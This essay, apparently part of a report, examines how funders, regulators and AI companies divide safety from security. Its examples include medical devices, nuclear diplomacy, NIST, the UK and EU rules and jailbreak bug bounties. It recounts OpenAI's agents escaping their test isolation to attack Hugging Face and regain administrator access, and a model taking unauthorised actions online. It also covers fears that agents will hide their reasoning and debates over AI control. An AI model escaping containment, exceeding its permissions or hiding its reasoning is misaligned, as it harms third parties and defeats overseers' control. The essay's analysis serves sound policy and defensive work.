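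## How laboratories, governments and researchers divide the work

A test that covers both accidents and attacks is useful only if someone funds it and someone has to act on the result. Research funders, regulators and AI companies have often assigned safety and security to different people under different rules, and some problems have ended up as nobody's responsibility.

### Safety rules that overlooked attackers

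Medical devices are the clearest example. An insulin pump that a hacker can reprogram may be as dangerous as one with a faulty valve, so manufacturers' general duty to manage risks should have covered both. Yet US regulators had to issue cybersecurity guidance in 2014, and Congress had to pass legislation in 2022, as Qi and colleagues recount.

This history is good evidence that a general duty to manage risk doesn't make companies think about attackers. It doesn't show how many patients the omission harmed or whether devices became safer after 2022.

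US research funders divided the work in a similar way. The National Science Foundation's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems paid for work on rare disasters, unfamiliar conditions and human error, but excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded that research through a separate programme, so the exclusion alone doesn't show that the country spent too little on it.

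The division is awkward for a project that concerns both. Suppose a team wanted to find out whether training the hospital's assistant to make fewer dosing errors also made it easier to hijack. One programme could pay for the work on errors and the other for the work on hijacking, but the team's question is how the two are connected. The programmes' rules show that this obstacle existed, but not that it left any good project unfunded.

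AI companies, too, paid little attention to how attackers might defeat their models. Qi and colleagues' word count for Meta's Llama 2 report was one sign of this, and they add that reports from OpenAI and Google also rarely examined the question systematically. Companies have since narrowed this gap, and the system cards for recent Claude and GPT models give success rates for prompt injections.

Academic researchers were less divided than the funding rules suggest. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* summarises a review of peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with human extinction, and the rest covered engineering problems and cybersecurity. Many academics were therefore already studying security and calling it safety research. The review may make the fields look closer than they were, because it left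 out the unreviewed papers and forum posts in which many alignment researchers publish.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments separated nuclear safety from nuclear security long before LLMs existed. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents, such as a reactor meltdown, while nuclear security means stopping people from causing harm on purpose, for instance by stealing material for a bomb. Negotiators dealt with the two separately, and each came to have its own laws and habits of sharing information.

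The United States had a practical reason to keep safety and security apart. Explaining to another country how to prevent an accident made both countries safer, but explaining how it guarded its own weapons might reveal weaknesses to a thief or an enemy. Qi and colleagues, one of whom, Jeffrey Ding, has studied this history, write that American officials often found it more feasible to share safety techniques than security ones.

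Translation made this harder, because Chinese and Russian each use one word (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*) for both safety and security. An American offer to discuss safety could sound like an offer to discuss guards and locks as well, so negotiators had to spell out what they meant. Qi and colleagues expect the same trouble with AI. If the United States proposed an agreement on "AI safety" that also covered attacks, countries used to separate talks might be surprised by its scope. They infer this from the nuclear case and cite no AI negotiation that failed over the word.

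Sharing safety techniques and keeping security techniques secret would suit some AI research. A hospital could publish its method for checking doses without helping an attacker, but it should not publish a list of emails that still fool its assistant. Other research is harder to classify. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests is a safety test, but its results include the requests that got through, which an attacker could use. Officials would have to decide case by case what to release.

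Governments may also decide to release nothing. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but chose not to publish it. Outside researchers therefore cannot check whether the framework covers accidents as well as attacks.

The nuclear precedent is also weaker support for separation than it looks. In 2023, after the nuclear safety and security communities had worked separately for decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency suggested that they would benefit from collaborating more and sharing what they know.

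### Present rules in the US, the UK and the EU

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. It tells developers to learn about safety from fields such as transport and healthcare, and recommends its own Cybersecurity Framework for security. A company that follows all the advice will consider both, but a safety team that reads only the safety part may repeat a mistake made in healthcare, where manufacturers overlooked hackers.

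In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Britain and the United States declined to sign a declaration calling for "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at a summit in Paris that same month, according to Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025). Four months later, the American government also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

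Axios warns that a narrow definition might leave out ethical problems such as biased decisions. In Britain, the announcement itself implies this exclusion. If the hospital's assistant gives worse advice to patients who write poor English, that is a safety failure, but no longer one the institute is meant to look for. However, the institute still studies misaligned models under its new name. In its test of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions on the internet with no outside attacker involved.

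The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers both subjects in one chapter, "Safety and Security", for developers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs writes a single framework for both subjects and reports on each model to the EU's AI Office.

The chapter still keeps the two duties separate. The safety commitment requires developers to keep a model's risks acceptable even when someone tries to jailbreak it, and the security commitment requires them to protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. The code therefore treats jailbreaks as a safety matter, whereas Qi and colleagues class them as security failures. A company that assigns work by the commitments' titles would give jailbreaks to its safety team, which might have less experience of determined attackers than its security team.

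Lin and colleagues expect separate regulations for safety and security to be better targeted. Safety rules would emphasise testing before release, and security rules would require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend working on both at once. They want governments to strengthen the security around models' weights and the techniques used to build them, and both governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures. Neither proposal is based on a comparison of places that tried different rules, so their benefits are predictions.

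The Hugging Face attack is a reason to doubt that regulators can divide the duties as neatly as Lin and colleagues suggest. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, when a safety rule of this kind would apply and the company most needed good isolation and a fast response. A law that required more testing of dangerous abilities without setting security standards for the laboratories doing it could lead to more such incidents.

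Courts may also treat the two kinds of failure differently. In an example from Qi and colleagues, an American court could hold a company liable if it releases a model with no guardrails and the model hurts someone. If the company followed the best available practice and a user broke the guardrails, the court might decide that the user caused the harm. The company could also point out that the industry has no settled standard for stopping such attacks. American law on this is unclear, but if courts take that view, companies will have a reason to describe harmful incidents as attacks.

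OpenAI could not defend itself in the Hugging Face case by saying that a user had broken its guardrails, because no user had. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that companies should be liable for what their agents do and that policymakers should make this explicit. Clear liability would give a company the same reason to prevent intrusions whether its engineers attributed them to the model's training or to the network.

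### Which flaws companies pay to hear about

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws privately. AI companies have reached different decisions about whether a jailbreak counts as such a flaw.

OpenAI excluded jailbreaks when it opened its bug bounty programme in April 2023, saying that problems with a model's answers are not separate bugs that can be fixed one by one. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many dangerous subjects, in what it called a model safety bug bounty. Google's AI programme of October 2025 excluded jailbreaks but paid for attacks that made a product leak private data or take an action the user had not authorised. An indirect prompt injection with either effect could therefore earn a reward.

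A rule like Google's is easy to apply, because a reviewer can check whether data left the system. But it can also direct attention away from some of the worst outcomes. In the hospital example, an injection that made the assistant forward a record would clearly qualify, but one that made it give the nurse a false summary might not, even though a resulting wrong dose could hurt the patient more than the leak. The size of this effect is unknown, because companies don't publish data on what outsiders chose not to look for.

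### The dispute between the two communities in 2026

In *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (TIME, October 2026), Booth reported that the two communities were clashing over how to keep AI under control and who decides whether it is safe. People in both had been arguing in public since the summer, mostly about the attack on Hugging Face.

Many safety researchers saw the attack as a failure of alignment and a sign of worse to come. Kapoor and Narayanan report that these researchers expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning, alignment to become harder, and incidents to become more common and more damaging as models improve. Hall describes the strongest statements of this view in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused Anthropic and OpenAI, another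 former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who helps lead Anthropic's alignment research, agreed and put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

Security specialists mostly saw the Hugging Face incident as OpenAI's failure to take ordinary precautions. Horatau (2026) points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents could all reach one shared component with network access. Engineers have known about this kind of mistake for more than 30 years, which is why web browser makers add further barriers around the sandbox, assuming that someone will eventually break out of it. Joshua Saxe, who has long followed AI safety, makes a similar complaint in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*. He found the attack alarming because the industry had known it could happen.

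Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents, and that better security may be the more attainable place to start because alignment looks much harder to work on. Someone who shares Hubinger's fears could accept this, since it is a claim about where effort would bring results soonest.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The security specialists have the better case about what would have prevented this attack, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have been enough. Whether those methods will work against more capable agents is still an open question. Hall notes that existing practices developed against human attackers, who, unlike agents, need to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne told Hall that thousands of capable agents working together will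 eventually find a way. OpenAI's agents provide some evidence for this, since they regained administrator access to the shared software after the company tried to repair it.

The incidents are much weaker evidence for the forecast of catastrophe. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that the misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, so people had a warning and time to react. A safety researcher can reply that a later model might hide its tracks better, and the events of July don't rule this out.

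Kapoor and Narayanan call their position a middle ground, though on the main question it is closer to the security specialists'. They think extra money will achieve more if companies spend it on control, meaning security measures designed for AI agents, than on alignment. Unlike Horatau, they regard control as an unsolved research problem as well as a matter of applying old lessons. They recommend better methods, tools that make known methods easy to use, and changes within companies so that staff actually use them. In arguing for the last of these, they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions and had paid too little attention to risks during testing.

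Some of the dispute is about which experts policymakers hear from. On 16 September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed US senators on the dangers of AI. Lee (2026), in *Secure What Is Already Here*, complains that none of the three had made a career in cybersecurity, forensics or incident response. In Lee's division of the work, safety researchers define how a system should behave, and security specialists test the system and the barriers around it. When the system crosses a barrier, forensic investigators reconstruct what happened and incident responders contain the damage.

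The investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not follow this division. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations known for work on AI safety, did the forensic reconstruction and spent about $400,000 in six days on access to AI models. They could explain the agents' reasoning in detail, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, which is a real drawback of examining only one side of an incident. This exclusion doesn't prove Lee's point about expertise, because security specialists working under the same agreement would have faced the same limit.

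The distinction between security and safety failures may matter little to a victim in the first hours of an attack. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. It had to shut the intruders out whether they were criminals or someone else's misaligned agents.

The communities also cooperate more than TIME's headline suggests. In August, more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, HackerOne and Trail of Bits, signed an open letter from OpenAI calling for collective work on cyberdefence. But signing a letter takes little effort, and this one is not evidence that safety and security teams had begun testing systems together.

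Employers' priorities may explain part of the distance between security and safety work. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*, a post from August 2026 by the founder of the Australian company Mileva Security Labs, argues that security specialists put ransomware, data leaks and breaches of regulations ahead of misaligned AI because their employers pay them to prevent those problems, not because they reject worries about misalignment. The founder reports that people who take the company's course usually finish it alarmed about AI safety. Those people had chosen or been willing to study the subject, and the company sells the course, so this is weak evidence about the profession as a whole.

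### Security of AI, with AI and from AI

In *AI Security*, a short post from November 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier offers a simpler division of the field into security *of* AI, security *with* AI and security *from* AI. He urges researchers to know which of these they are working on. He doesn't define the terms, but the prepositions suggest a reading. Protecting the hospital's assistant from injected instructions would be security of AI, using a model to find weaknesses in the hospital's software would be security with AI, and protecting the hospital from someone else's rogue agents would be security from AI.

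On this reading, much of what safety researchers call loss of control belongs to security from AI, so security specialists could work on it without accepting any forecast about extinction. Harm that involves no breach, such as a mistake about a dose, has no obvious place in this division. The division also sorts research projects better than incidents, because a single incident can fall into more than one category. For example, OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to attack software, which concerns security with AI, when it lost control of them and Hugging Face needed security from AI.

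In June, the founder of Mileva Security Labs listed three meanings of "AI security" in *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*. Two match Schneier's "security of AI" and "security with AI". The third is protecting leading AI companies' models from theft by foreign governments. The founder fears that work on the third will draw attention and money away from weaknesses in the models themselves, which would still affect every customer even if the models could not be stolen.

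The RAND recommendations and the EU code both use "security" mostly to mean protecting models from theft, which gives some support to the fear that this work is crowding out work on jailbreaks and prompt injections. But the code also requires developers to defend against jailbreaks, under the heading of safety, and companies publish far more about injections than they did in 2023. To show that crowding out is happening, someone would have to compare spending on both kinds of work over several years, including work that companies and governments classify as safety.
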